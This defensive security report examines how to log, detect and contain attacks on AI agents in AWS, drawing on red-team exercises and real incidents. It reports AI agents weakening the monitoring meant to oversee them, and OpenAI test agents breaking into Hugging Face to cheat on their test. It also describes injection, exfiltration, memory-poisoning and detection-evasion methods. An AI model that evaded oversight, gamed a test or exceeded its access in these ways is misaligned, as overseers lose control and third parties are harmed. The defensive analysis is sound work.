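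These identifiers are reliable only if the code that supplies them has not been compromised. AWS fills in every field of the invocation log except the labels, which come from the caller. An attacker who can only talk to the agent can't change the labels, but one who can run code on the agent's machine can put another customer's identifier in them or stop the trace. If the attacker could run code there, the investigator should rely on the role, time and request identifier that AWS recorded.

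DNS lookups are harder to match to a conversation because the query log identifies only the machine. AWS notes that for some managed services, such as Lambda, the machine may not be visible in the customer's account. Testers reduce this uncertainty by using fresh names for their lookups.

An investigator who finds the session can't always tell which document was behind the attack. The prompt may contain several documents, or the instruction may have come from the agent's long-term memory, as in Zenity's AgentCorruption experiment. In that case, the investigator has to find the earlier session in which the attacker planted it, and the logs of that session may no longer exist.

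### Four outcomes for a test step

For each step of a test, the team can write down one of four outcomes:

- Not recorded: no log that the company keeps has a line for the step.
- Recorded: a line exists, but somebody has to search for it.
- Visible on a dashboard: the step stands out in a view that defenders normally check, without anyone telling them what to look for.
- Alerted: a rule matched the step and sent a message to somebody responsible for responding.

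Teams often assume that an event in the logs also triggered an alert, partly because of how they check. After the exercise, a tester searches CloudTrail for the event that shows the secret being read and finds it within seconds. But the tester already knows the role, the minute and the region, which defenders don't know during a real attack. Testers can avoid this mistake by asking the defenders what they noticed before giving them any details.

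An alert rule can also look correct but never fire. On AWS, many companies build alerts with EventBridge, a service that compares events with rules and passes on the matches. AWS's *Amazon EventBridge EventBus announces support for read-only API events from CloudTrail* (2023) says customers have to opt in before a rule receives read-only events. AWS's current documentation describes three states for a rule: off, on without read-only management events, and on with all management events. Reading a secret is a read-only event. A company can therefore write a good rule for secret reads, switch it on without opting in, see the reads in CloudTrail and receive no alerts.

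A worked example on AWS's compute blog uses the third state. Its rule matches reads of secrets made with AWS's command-line tool. This would be useful against a person typing commands with a stolen key, but it would miss the invoice agent, whose code calls AWS through a programming library. An attacker can also evade the rule by changing the software name, which the caller supplies.

Investigators can miss read-only events for other reasons too. According to AWS's *Logging management events*, customers can choose whether a trail, the setting that keeps CloudTrail records beyond 90 days, stores reads, writes or both. If it stores only writes, an investigator looking four months later will find no record of the secret being read. CloudTrail's console also shows one region at a time, so a defender looking at Frankfurt will not see that a secret was read in Ireland.

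AWS's documentation is inconsistent about whether model calls are read-only. *Resource Hijacking*, an entry in AWS's catalogue of attack techniques, says they are, and warns that a view filtered to show only changes will hide them. But in AWS's sample CloudTrail record of a model call, from 2023, the call is marked as not read-only. A tester can check which applies by opening the record of a recent model call from the account.

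Dashboards are a weak defence against a small theft. AWS has ready-made dashboards for Bedrock, but it says their table of individual invocations needs the invocation log. Without that log, defenders mostly see totals, which the hypothetical attack would raise by one or two model calls on a day with thousands.

### Two published detection rules

Elastic, a company that sells search and security software, publishes many of its alert rules, so defenders can see exactly what sets them off. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* (2026) looks for two events in order:

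> First: a long-term key successfully lists the available models.
> Then: within 15 minutes, the same key successfully calls a model.

A long-term key belongs to an IAM user and, unlike a role's temporary credentials, does not expire automatically. The rule is aimed at thieves who steal such a key, list the models it can use and then run them at the owner's expense. Listing models and calling one are each normal, but a production system is less likely to do both because its code already names the model it uses. Most production systems also run under roles rather than IAM users.

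The main false alarm is a developer new to Bedrock, who may well use a long-term key to list the models and try one a minute later. Elastic suggests checking that the key belongs to a known engineer, and moving such work to roles so that the pattern becomes rarer.

The rule doesn't detect the theft of an agent's credentials because it matches only keys with the prefix that AWS gives to long-term keys, and an execution role's temporary credentials have a different prefix. It also misses thieves who already know which model they want, those who wait longer than 15 minutes, and calls through bedrock-mantle, which have a different event source.

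Elastic's second rule is closer to the attacks on managed platforms. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Resource Created with IAM Execution Role* checks the audit log every five minutes for this pattern:

One detection rule matches any successful request that includes a role and creates an agent runtime, code interpreter, browser or harness, unless AgentCore itself or CloudFormation made the request.

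CloudFormation is AWS's tool for creating resources from a template. The rule catches an attacker who is allowed to pass roles to AgentCore and creates a new tool to gain a powerful role, the danger BeyondTrust described. It works with default logging because creating a resource is a management event. Starting a session in the new tool is a data event, which default logging doesn't record, so defenders learn that the tool exists but can't tell whether anyone used it.

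Ordinary deployments cause most of the false alarms. Every AgentCore runtime needs a role, so each new agent sets off the rule unless the company deploys it through CloudFormation rather than another tool, such as Terraform. Elastic suggests filtering on the name of the deployment software. Filtering on the identity that runs deployments is safer, because an attacker can copy the software's name much more easily than obtain that identity's credentials.

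The exception for CloudFormation makes the alerts more manageable but leaves a gap, because an attacker who can use CloudFormation could create the same tool without triggering an alert. The rule also covers only new resources, so it would not fire if an attacker took over an existing agent or gave one a stronger role. It does not check how much access the attached role grants, so an analyst has to read the role's policy for each alert.

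Neither rule would detect the attack through the supplier's document, because that attack creates nothing and uses no long-term key. Elastic's *First Time Seen AWS Secret Value Accessed in Secrets Manager* (2020), in a version from 2025, might detect it, since it raises an alert the first time an identity reads a secret through a program. The theft of the accounting password would trigger this alert if the invoice agent had never read a secret before, but not if the agent already reads its own database password every morning.

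A defender could fix this by alerting whenever a role reads a secret for the first time. That requires a list of the secrets each agent normally reads, and a company with that list can limit the agent's role to those secrets. IAM will then block the theft, and the company can alert on the denied request instead.

When a model streams its answer piece by piece, AWS writes two management events, one for the call and one when the answer is complete. If the trail also stores Bedrock data events, it receives a copy of both. One question can therefore produce four log lines, and an alarm that counts lines may report a surge when the number of calls has not changed.

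### Keeping the agent away from its own logs

If a role can switch off a log, an attacker who controls the role can hide everything that follows. An agent's role usually needs to write log entries, but it never needs to choose what AWS logs or to delete old records. The company should deny it permission to:

- stop or edit the CloudTrail trail
- change the settings of the model invocation log
- disconnect the DNS query log from a VPC
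- delete flow logs, log groups or files in the log bucket
- disable alert rules

These denials are best set for the whole organisation. Yeboah-Duako and Datta found that some serverless applications already hold such permissions without needing them. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its own agents had weakened the monitoring meant to oversee them, so these limits are useful even without an outside attacker.

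A Bedrock API key, which a program presents to call a model, can also give an agent a way around its limits. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock API Key Used for Destructive or Anti-Recovery Action* points out that the standard policy behind such a key allows its holder to delete guardrails and disable invocation logging. A developer may give an agent this key believing that it can only run models.

Elastic's rule raises an alert when someone uses an API key for such a change, even if AWS refuses the request. It doesn't cover the same change made by an execution role with ordinary credentials, so the company needs a similar rule for its agents' roles. Authorised maintenance can set off either rule, but changes to logging should be rare enough for someone to check every one.

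Nuth also recommends an alert whenever anyone reads the invocation log's settings, because thieves check them to see whether the company is recording their prompts. This is a good early sign, but reading a setting is presumably a read-only event, so an EventBridge rule would need the opt-in state to catch it. Security scanners also have legitimate reasons to read the same setting. Prowler, which checks cloud accounts for misconfigurations, tests whether invocation logging is on. The company would have to exempt the scanner's identity from the alert and then protect that identity carefully.

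A company can keep CloudTrail files in a separate account that the agent's role can't reach, because AWS can deliver files from several accounts to one place. AWS delivers the invocation log only to the same account and region as the model calls, so the company has to copy it elsewhere itself. Until it does, anyone who can delete files from the log's bucket can delete the prompts. The agent's trace needs the most caution because the agent's own code writes it, so an attacker who runs code on the machine can falsify it without any cloud permission.

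A tester can check these limits in a copy of the deployment by trying each change from the agent's role. IAM should refuse every attempt. The tester should also record whether any refusal produced an alert.

### Whether to keep every prompt

Full prompt logs are the most useful evidence of an injection and also the most sensitive. In the invented attack, the hidden instruction appears only in the invocation log and in the document itself, which the attacker may later replace with a clean version. Without the log, a company may know that its agent read a password but never find out why. It then can't search for other documents with the same instruction or tell which other conversations they affected.

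The audit log is no substitute, because AWS keeps content out of it. AWS's sample record of a model call includes the model's name but not the question sent to it. AWS's *Understanding Gateway CloudTrail Events*, written while AgentCore was in preview, states that AWS redacts request and response contents in the data events for AgentCore's gateway.

The log puts customers' questions, extracts from their invoices and the agent's answers in one bucket, although the company otherwise keeps this data apart. Analysts who can read that bucket can read every customer's conversations, even if they have no access to the invoices. Data protection laws such as the EU's GDPR require companies to collect no more personal data than they need, and it is hard to argue that a security team needs every conversation for years.

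Secrets in the logs are a more immediate problem. At 10:02:07, the agent's code sends the accounting password to the model, and the invocation log stores it as plain text. An attacker who can read the log can then get the password without access to the secrets store. AWS similarly warns developers never to put credentials in their bedrock-mantle labels, because CloudTrail copies the labels word for word when data events are on.

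Cost is probably a weaker objection. One of AWS's sample records shows a call with 18,694 input tokens (pieces of text, about four characters each) and 356 output tokens, or roughly 76 kB. An agent that makes 50,000 such calls a day would produce about 3.8 GB of logs. If storing and indexing a gigabyte costs $1, and a million input tokens also cost $1, the logs would cost about $4 a day and the model's input about $935. Security products that charge more per gigabyte could change this, but the price would have to be very high for logging to cost as much as the model calls.

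AWS includes prompts and answers of up to 100 kB in the log entry and stores anything larger as a separate file in S3. The sample call is close to that limit, and an agent that reads long documents will often exceed it. A company that sends its logs only to CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, may therefore lack the longest prompts, where an attacker has the most room to hide an instruction. It should set up an S3 destination as well.

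The setting also applies to all Bedrock model calls in an account and region. The customer can choose which formats to log, such as text or images, but not which agents. Switching it on for the invoice agent might therefore record a personnel agent's conversations about sick leave. The company can avoid this by putting the agents in separate accounts, which also limits what either could reach after an attack.

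Nuth advises companies to switch on prompt logging in every account and region. Prowler recommends the same, but its advice is better because it adds that companies should restrict access to the logs, encrypt them and limit how long they keep them. Full logging is easiest to justify for agents that read material from outsiders and have access to valuable data, such as the invoice agent. For an internal agent that only reads public documentation, a trace with tool names and identifiers may be enough.

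For the invoice agent, it is sensible to keep full prompts for perhaps 60 days, and the audit log and the identifiers in the trace for a year or more. Only a few investigators should be able to open the prompts, and CloudTrail should record each time they do, which requires data events for the log bucket. The company should also remove known secrets from its copy of the log and replace any password that appears in the original. The drawback of keeping prompts so briefly is that if an attacker plants an instruction in the agent's memory in January and nobody notices until April, the prompt that planted it will be gone.

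## Red-team exercises against working agents

In a red-team exercise, testers attack a whole agent, so they see how its model, permissions, network and monitoring work together. A permission audit or a set of network probes tests only one control at a time. Several companies have published accounts of red-team exercises, though only some give figures.

### NVIDIA's six months of assessments

In July 2026, NVIDIA's AI Red Team described the agents it had assessed over the previous six months. They ranged from simple coding tools to assistants that run continuously, and most took requests through a chat. When the team could exploit an agent, it usually found the same weaknesses:

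- **No access control.** Some agents held individual employees' credentials but answered any authorised user of the internal network.
- **Arbitrary code execution.** Many agents had a command-line tool. Others could write to files that another program would later run.
- **No egress control.** Testers could connect the agent's machine directly to their own server.
- **Exposed secrets.** Passwords and tokens lay in plain text in places the agent could read, such as code repositories and command histories.

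Together, these weaknesses let someone on the internal network talk to the agent, run code on its machine, find a password there and send it out.

NVIDIA recommends the following controls, in rough order of importance:

1. Let only specific, authenticated users talk to the agent.
2. Run commands only in a hardened sandbox that cannot change its own configuration.
3. Refuse outbound connections by default, and allow only those the task requires.
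4. Keep secrets in a dedicated store, and issue short-lived tokens where possible.
5. Install software packages only from approved sources.
6. Give the agent only the tools it needs.
7. Limit the permanent storage it can use.
8. Use recent frontier models, particularly where one model judges another's actions.

This order suits an internal assistant better than the invoice agent. An internal assistant has a short list of authorized users, but the invoice agent has to answer every customer. Access control also wouldn't stop a supplier's poisoned document, which would reach the invoice agent during an approved session. The invoice agent's owner should probably put egress rules and narrow permissions first.

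NVIDIA gives no counts, so we can't tell what share of the agents lacked egress controls. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA research shows how agentic AI fails under attack* describes a separate study by NVIDIA and Lakera AI that released more than ten thousand traces of attack and defence runs. But its case study covers a single research assistant, so it can't show how common the four weaknesses are.

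### Egress limits and the chat window

Tight egress rules slowed NVIDIA's testers because they had to make every request through the agent instead of working on its machine directly. They had to restart sessions after refusals, keep the conversation on course and get answers past output filters. NVIDIA reports that this also made the results less reliable, but doesn't measure the loss of speed or reliability. The restriction should also help defenders by leaving a written record of attacks that pass through the model, if the invocation log is on.

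Egress rules did not stop the testers from getting credentials out of the agent through the chat window over several messages. The owner can't block this route without blocking the agent's answers, so the remedy is to keep secrets where the agent can't read them.

In a cloud account, this remedy works for stored passwords but not for the execution role's temporary credentials, so the owner still needs to limit the role's permissions and, ideally, restrict the networks from which it can be used.

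### Red Hat's test with a model that never refuses

In May 2026, Red Hat published a test in which Roy Belio ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on IBM's cloud using OpenShift, Red Hat's platform for running programs in containers. Belio wrote 15 automated probes in six categories of attack, which together sent the agent 91 prompts, and repeated them under three configurations.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused every attack prompt, so Belio eventually used a modified version of the open model Qwen3.5-35B that no longer refused anything. The aim was to leave only the controls around the model to stop an attack. Using such a model is a strong form of assumed compromise, so the results don't indicate how often an ordinary model would comply with the attack prompts.

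In the first configuration, the agent's tools ran in the same place as its API keys and other sensitive settings. In the second, the tools ran in a separate sandbox with no credentials they could read, and a network policy restricted outbound traffic. The third added a classifier, a small model that screens prompts for injection. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded:

| Attack | No controls | Sandbox and network policy | Classifier added |
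|---|---|---|---|
| Credential theft | 50–67 | 0 | 0 |
| Control of the container cluster | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Disguised instructions | 56 | 11 | 0 |
| Escape from the sandbox | 50 | 38 | 0 |
| Misuse of tools | 17–40 | 20–38 | 17–50 |
| Poisoning of memory or settings | 25–67 | 17–25 | 33–50 |

Credential theft fell to zero because the sandbox had no credentials. The attacks on the cluster failed because the network policy blocked connections to the cluster's control server.

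The evidence for the classifier is weaker. Red Hat credits it with stopping disguised instructions, but most of that drop, from 56% to 11%, came before Belio added it. The groups were also tiny, since 91 prompts across 15 probes is about six per probe. The figures of 56% and 11% match five and one successes out of nine, so the classifier may have stopped just one more prompt. Even if the true success rate were 28%, nine attempts would all fail about 5% of the time:

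> (1 − 0.28)^9 ≈ 0.05

The zero for credential theft also comes from few prompts, but there the design explains the result.

The classifier missed plainly worded requests to read a file and send it to an outside server. Its developer had trained it to spot text that tries to override a model's instructions, and these requests simply gave the agent a task.

In the second configuration, 38% of the automated sandbox escape attempts counted as successes, but Belio also tried eight ways of gaining administrator rights inside the sandbox and all of them failed. The automated scoring may have counted something short of a real escape. Red Hat warns against relying on the protection that blocked Belio's eight attempts, because it was an accidental effect of how the sandbox ran commands.

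The network policy was also meant to allow DNS lookups only through the cluster's own servers, but it allowed them to any server, and Belio used this gap to get a file's contents out. A rule that identified the DNS servers by their labels closed the gap. Naming the DNS service's address in the policy hadn't worked, because the platform replaces that address before it applies the policy. Red Hat doesn't report whether the cluster's servers would still pass on lookups for an attacker's domain. If they do, as AWS's resolver did in Gebala's VPC, the owner also needs to filter lookups by domain name.

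None of the controls stopped memory poisoning, in which the agent saves an attacker's instructions for later sessions. The agent is supposed to write to its memory, which requires no credentials or network access. The higher rates after Belio added the classifier are probably noise, because one or two prompts could account for them. Red Hat cites research in which detectors based on a single model missed 66% of poisoned memories because each looked harmless by itself. In the same research, a method that compared the conclusions drawn from several memories cut attack success from 100% to 2%.

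### Detection, and how little time it may have

NVIDIA and Red Hat tested whether attacks worked, but neither reports whether defenders noticed them. Block's *How We Red-Teamed Our Own AI Agent* covers both. The payments company's red team tried to compromise an employee's laptop using goose, an open-source agent that Block developed.

The testers first hid instructions in calendar invitations, hoping that employees would ask goose about their day. They sent about 50 a day for roughly five days without success. They then held a fake training session and persuaded people to load a poisoned workflow, but a typing error stopped the attack. Finally, they approached goose's developers with an invented bug report, and an employee ran the poisoned workflow while investigating the report.

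Block's monitoring flagged unusual behaviour shortly afterwards, and the detection team isolated the affected system. Block doesn't say how long this took or what the simulated malware had collected by then. The company later stopped calendars from automatically showing invitations from unknown outsiders. It also changed goose to display a workflow's instructions and remove hidden text, and improved its matching of agent behaviour with system events.

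Even a quick human response may be too slow to stop an attack in a cloud account. In April 2026, Unit 42 published an experiment with Zealot, an AI attacker it had built from several cooperating agents. Zealot went from initial access to data theft in two to three minutes, according to daily.dev's *'Zealot' Shows What AI's Capable of in Staged Cloud Attack*. It attacked a Google Cloud environment rather than an agent, so only its speed is relevant here.

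That is close to a best case for the attacker. Unit 42 had deliberately misconfigured the environment, and people sometimes had to step in when Zealot kept pursuing irrelevant targets. In SC Media's *AI-driven cloud attacks reach 'functional' maturity, says Unit 42*, Heath Renfrow of the security company Fenix24 described the target as a "pre-weakened environment".

But even a much slower attack would strain ordinary alerting. Elastic's AgentCore rule, for example, checks the audit log every five minutes. If the log were up to date at every moment, a check would fall within a two-and-a-half-minute attack only half the time:

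> 2.5 minutes / 5 minutes = 50%

An analyst would still have to read the alert and act on it. Unit 42 argues that defenders need to raise alerts and contain compromised resources within seconds, which requires automation.

Automatic containment can also shut down a healthy agent by mistake, so it works best for actions the agent never needs. For example, Zealot granted itself an extra storage permission, which the invoice agent has no reason to do. A company could block the invoice agent's role as soon as the agent tries this, but it is better to have IAM deny the request, because that involves no delay. Unit 42 notes that stopping any one step in Zealot's attack would have stalled the operation.

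### Fixed controls and model-level defences

Security teams disagree about whether to put most of their effort into fixed controls or model-level defences. Fixed controls, such as IAM policies and egress rules, apply regardless of what the model outputs. Model-level defences include training the model to resist manipulation and adding filters that inspect its inputs or actions.

NVIDIA favours fixed controls, arguing that any defence run by a language model is unreliable in the same way as the agent's own model. Its testers got past such defences by making harmful requests look like routine work.

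Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a prompt that looked like ordinary work but included a step that sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so the model-level defences had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concludes that only egress controls and limits on file access would have stopped the theft, a conclusion made more credible by the fact that Anthropic sells the model that failed.

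The case for model-level defences is that they are improving quickly. NVIDIA itself says that frontier models are harder to manipulate. Anthropic's July 2026 tests compare Claude Opus 4.8 with its successor, Opus 5. The table gives the percentage of injection attempts that succeeded, with both models using extended reasoning:

| Setting | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 with filters | Opus 5 | Opus 5 with filters |
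|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7.03 | 2.09 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Web browsing | 31.5 | 0.08 | 3.70 | 0 |

In the browsing test, adding filters to the older model helped more than switching to the newer one. The filters were Anthropic's strongest and ran in its own product, so a company that builds its own agent may need to find equivalent ones. The coding results may overstate Opus 5's resistance to attack, because the automated attacker was trained against earlier models.

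The averages hide large differences between scenarios. Opus 5's 3.70% attack success rate without filters corresponds to about 48 successes in 1,290 browsing attempts, all in 11 of the 129 scenarios. Each scenario allowed ten attempts, so about 43% of attempts succeeded in those 11. An owner can't tell from the average whether their own agent's situation is closer to those 11 scenarios or to the other 118.

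A model's refusals on one set of prompts also don't reliably predict its behaviour elsewhere. Claude Opus 4.6 refused everything in Red Hat's trial. But VentureBeat reports that when the same model operated a graphical interface in another test, attackers had a 78.6% chance of success by the 200th attempt without safeguards, and 57.1% with them. They never succeeded in a restricted coding environment.

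Tests with a fixed set of attacks can miss what a determined person would find. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of Claude Code's automatic safety check that recorded no successful injections in 720 runs. A researcher's targeted attack then succeeded roughly 60–80% of the time on a small sample. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attempt to find such weaknesses before release by training a model to attack other models. OpenAI says its latest models have saturated the commonly used tests.

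Fixed controls such as allowlists have also failed. The allowlist for Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, included Anthropic's own API, which the product needs to work. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent upload a user's documents through that API to an attacker's account. Anthropic added a proxy that accepts only requests with the session's own token. Cowork's isolation also prevented customers' security software from monitoring the agent inside its virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators export event logs, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring.

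The disagreement is mostly about priorities. Anthropic recommends containing the agent first and steering the model second, and NVIDIA lists frontier models last. This order makes sense for any agent with valuable permissions. A filter that lets through one attack in 500 makes theft less likely, but the agent's role still determines whether a successful attacker can steal one invoice or the whole payroll.

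Model-level defences matter most where fixed rules can't separate good actions from bad. Egress rules don't detect poisoned memories, and IAM doesn't check whether an answer to a customer contains something it shouldn't. For the invoice agent, a sensible plan is to restrict the role's permissions and network access first, then filter suppliers' documents and anything the agent tries to save to memory.

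### Reading a published exercise

A successful exercise proves that an attack path existed in one deployment at one time. It can't show how common that path is, because the tested agents aren't a random sample. A company may test the agents it worries about most, and it has more reason to publish an exercise that found something. Failed attempts often go unreported. If Block had described only its third campaign, goose would look much easier to attack than it was, and readers might miss how much the result depended on deceiving a person.

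Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a large collection of successful attacks may contain many repeats of the same attack. The number of distinct weaknesses is more informative than the number of successful prompts, which partly depends on how long the testers kept going.

Most of the publishers also have something to sell. NVIDIA includes its own OpenShell among the sandboxes it recommends, Red Hat promotes OpenShift, and Unit 42 lists Palo Alto Networks products that it says detect Zealot's behaviour. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, advertises successful attacks on frontier models from every provider. Anthropic has the opposite incentive, since low attack success rates make its models more attractive.

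These interests probably affect the choice of results and remedies more than the account of whether an attack worked. Findings that embarrass the publisher deserve extra weight, such as the 24 thefts in Anthropic's 25 runs, or the plain requests that got past a classifier Red Hat lists as supported. Findings also deserve more weight if others can repeat the work. Red Hat describes its model, sandbox and network rules in enough detail for another OpenShift customer to try much the same test, while NVIDIA's account gives too little detail for that.

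## Incidents in live cloud accounts

Authorised testers stop once they have shown that an attack path works, but real attackers go on to copy data, run up bills or demand money. The table compares five incidents by the permission that made each one possible, its outbound path and how somebody noticed it.

| Incident | Permission | Outbound path | How and when somebody noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model access, reported May 2024 | A stolen key could call language models | None needed, because the thieves called the cloud from outside | A security company's researchers saw it; time not disclosed |
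| Takeover of an AWS account, November 2025 | A stolen key led to a function with a stronger role | None needed to run models | A security company's researchers saw it |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | A shared credential had administrator rights on several clusters | Public web services and Hugging Face's own platform | Automated triage flagged it; exact time not disclosed |
| Extortion of an AWS customer, reported July 2026 | A stolen key opened the way to secrets, databases and new identities | Connections from the victim's machines; route of the stolen data not reported | Not reported |
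| Qubole's customers, October 2026 | Customers' roles trusted a supplier's account | None needed, because the data came straight from S3 | A security company saw suspicious activity at several customers |

In three of the five incidents, the attackers worked from their own computers using stolen credentials, so egress rules on the victims' networks would have made little difference.

### Theft of model access

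In May 2024, Sysdig, a company that sells cloud security software, described a kind of theft it named LLMjacking, in which thieves use stolen cloud credentials to run language models and the account's owner pays. In the attack it observed, the thieves took the credentials from a system running a vulnerable version of Laravel, a framework for building websites. Their script could check whether credentials worked at ten AI services, including Amazon Bedrock. Sysdig also found signs of a program that shares many stolen accounts among users without showing them the credentials, which suggests that the thieves meant to sell access.

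Sysdig estimated that such an attack could cost a victim over $46,000 a day. It reached this figure from the price and usage limits of Claude 2, then a current model:

> 500,000 tokens a minute × $0.016 per 1,000 tokens × 1,440 minutes × 4 regions = $46,080 a day

The price is the midpoint between $0.008 for input and $0.024 for output, which assumes equal amounts of each. With three input tokens for every output token, the average price would be $0.012 and the total $34,560. The estimate is a worst case, not an actual bill, and assumes that the thieves use the full limit in four regions all day.

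Four months later, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) raised the worst-case cost to over $100,000 a day for newer models such as Claude 3 Opus. In the traffic it observed, Sysdig counted more than 85,000 requests to Bedrock over several months, 61,000 of them within three hours on 11 July 2024. If each request used 2,000 tokens at the Claude 2 price, those three hours would have cost about $1,950, or $15,600 for a full day at the same rate. The 2,000 figure is a guess, and long conversations could use several times as many tokens. About 95% of the prompts Sysdig analysed were role-play. One apparently came from a student in Russia, where sanctions restrict access to such models.

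The thieves in the first case checked whether invocation logging was on, to avoid accounts that recorded their prompts. In the later attacks, some thieves deleted the logging setting. CloudTrail still recorded the deletion and the model calls that followed, though not the prompts. Some thieves also tried to enable models that the owner had never switched on, so leaving a model disabled is not reliable protection.

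Sysdig's sample log entries mark model calls as read-only, as does AWS's catalogue of attack techniques, but AWS's 2023 sample record does not. An EventBridge rule for model calls would therefore need the opt-in for read-only events. Thieves also began using Converse, a newer type of call, within 30 days of its release. CloudTrail records it under its own name, so a rule that matches only the older type misses it.

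On 28 November 2025, Sysdig observed an attacker gain full administrative access to an AWS account in eight minutes, according to TechNadu's *AI-Assisted Cloud Intrusion Compromises AWS Environment in 8 Minutes*. Techlomedia's *Hackers Used AI to Take Over an AWS Account* (2026) reports that the attacker found valid credentials in public S3 buckets. The buckets held data for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents to help a model answer.

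The attacker then inserted code into a function on Lambda, AWS's service for running small programs on demand, to gain stronger permissions. The finance team's code interpreter posed the same danger. Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes* quotes Sysdig's finding that the attacker compromised 19 identities and used Bedrock models and GPUs, the expensive chips that run AI models.

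Sysdig thinks a language model helped with the attack, partly because the attacker's script tried to connect to obviously invented account numbers such as 123456789012. Such attempts are worth an alert, since ordinary workloads have no reason to contact accounts that don't exist. The attacker became an administrator in a real account within minutes, which makes the Zealot experiment look less artificial.

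### Extortion in 72 hours

*Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a slower but more destructive attack investigated by the Israeli security company Sygnia. A lone attacker obtained an AWS access key through weaknesses in an internet-facing application. With AI's help, the attacker then did in 72 hours what Sygnia believes would otherwise have taken weeks, though nobody ran the same attack without AI for comparison.

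The attacker worked on several tasks at once:

- searching S3 files, application databases and AWS's secrets stores for more credentials
- creating new access keys and users, and changing deployment files, to keep access
- copying data out of databases
- disrupting services to put pressure on the victim, for example by blocking access to storage and reducing the number of running containers to zero

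The keys and users that an attacker creates make recovery harder because, unlike a role's temporary credentials, they remain until somebody finds and deletes them. An agent such as the invoice agent never needs to create users or keys, so its owner can deny it both permissions without affecting its work.

The attacker opened command channels from the victim's virtual machines and containers, which strict egress rules might have blocked. Muncaster does not say by which route the database contents left, or how and when the victim noticed the attack. Sygnia found gaps in the victim's monitoring, and extortion requires contacting the victim, so the victim may have first learned of the attack from the attacker. Sygnia recommends limiting outbound connections to approved destinations. It also recommends accepting cloud management calls only from trusted addresses, which would have made the stolen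 key much less useful from outside.

Unit 42 describes another intrusion in which AI agents took the master keys to the victim's cloud AI infrastructure. The attacker didn't need a previously unknown software flaw. The agents left an 80-page audit of the victim's security, listing dozens of weaknesses they had exploited.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a platform where people publish AI models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability reached the internet and then Hugging Face's production systems. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction, which concludes that the agents were trying to cheat. They had inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions to their test.

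According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents got in through a malicious dataset that ran code on a worker, a program that processes uploaded data. The worker had to read strangers' files, much as the invoice agent has to read suppliers' documents. The agents then took control of the underlying machine, collected credentials and moved into several clusters, which are groups of machines that run containers together.

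The published accounts describe several kinds of credential:

- secrets and tokens in the worker's own environment
- credentials from the cloud's metadata service
- 136 keys stored together in a single secret
- a key to the company's private network
- a shared credential with administrator rights on several clusters

The shared credential belonged to a connector between internal systems. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* explains that the connector had administrator rights because of a setup mistake. Each cluster's permission list would have shown one more administrator, but a reviewer would have needed to compare clusters to see that a single stolen credential opened them all. The 136 keys are a similar problem, because permission to read one secret gave access to everything those keys could open.

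The agents received instructions through ordinary public web services and sent results back through Hugging Face's own API and datasets on its platform. A blocklist of malicious domains would probably not have included any of these. A strict allowlist could have blocked the public services, but it might have had to allow Hugging Face's API, just as Claude Cowork's allowlist had to allow Anthropic's.

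Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions the agents took over four and a half days, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July 2026. Some of these took place on other companies' systems. Hugging Face estimates that the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure, as quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* reports that they took 13 hours to gain administrator rights. If both figures start from the same moment, the agents had about two more days inside after gaining those rights.

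Hugging Face has not disclosed exactly when it detected the intrusion, but on Thursday 16 July it wrote that it had done so "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July, after a weekend of activity. Its monitoring system uses a language model to sort security signals, and flagged the compromise by connecting several of them. But Kaspersky reports that the detection did not get the attention of the people on duty, and that staff had ignored several days of blocked attempts. According to noze, other security tools had also produced signals, but the system did not raise their severity enough. Under the four outcomes for a test step, much of this attack would have counted as recorded but not alerted.

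Hugging Face then changed its alerting so that a serious alert pages someone within minutes on any day. It also fixed the weaknesses in its data processing, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

To investigate the attack, Hugging Face first sent the attack records to commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines, and finished the work in hours, when it would usually take days. It advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need it.

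The known damage was small compared with what the agents could reach. Schneier on Security quotes the company's finding that the agents accessed only five datasets of customer content, all apparently connected with the test. They also read some records of search queries. An attacker with a different aim could presumably have taken much more with the same credentials.

### Qubole and the roles its customers left behind

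Qubole is a data-processing service that works inside its customers' AWS accounts. To let it in, a customer creates a role with a trust policy, which in the usual arrangement amounts to this:

> Allow: assume this role.
> Who: the supplier's AWS account.
> If: the request includes the agreed External ID.

The External ID is a value that the supplier includes in its requests to guard against the confused deputy problem. It gives much less protection against someone who has the supplier's credentials and knows the value.

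Morrow, Johnstone and Read (2026), in *Trusted by Default*, report that between 14 and 26 October 2026 an attacker used credentials from an AWS account associated with Qubole to assume roles in several customers' accounts. Every request that the researchers attributed to the attacker included an External ID and succeeded. No AI agent was involved, but a company that gives a supplier's agent access to its account may well use the same kind of role.

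Once inside, the attacker listed the account's resources, collected passwords and keys, and checked which keys still worked. The attacker also copied files from any S3 buckets the role could read, sometimes copying entire buckets in one session. The files went directly from S3 to the attacker, so they never passed through the customer's firewall.

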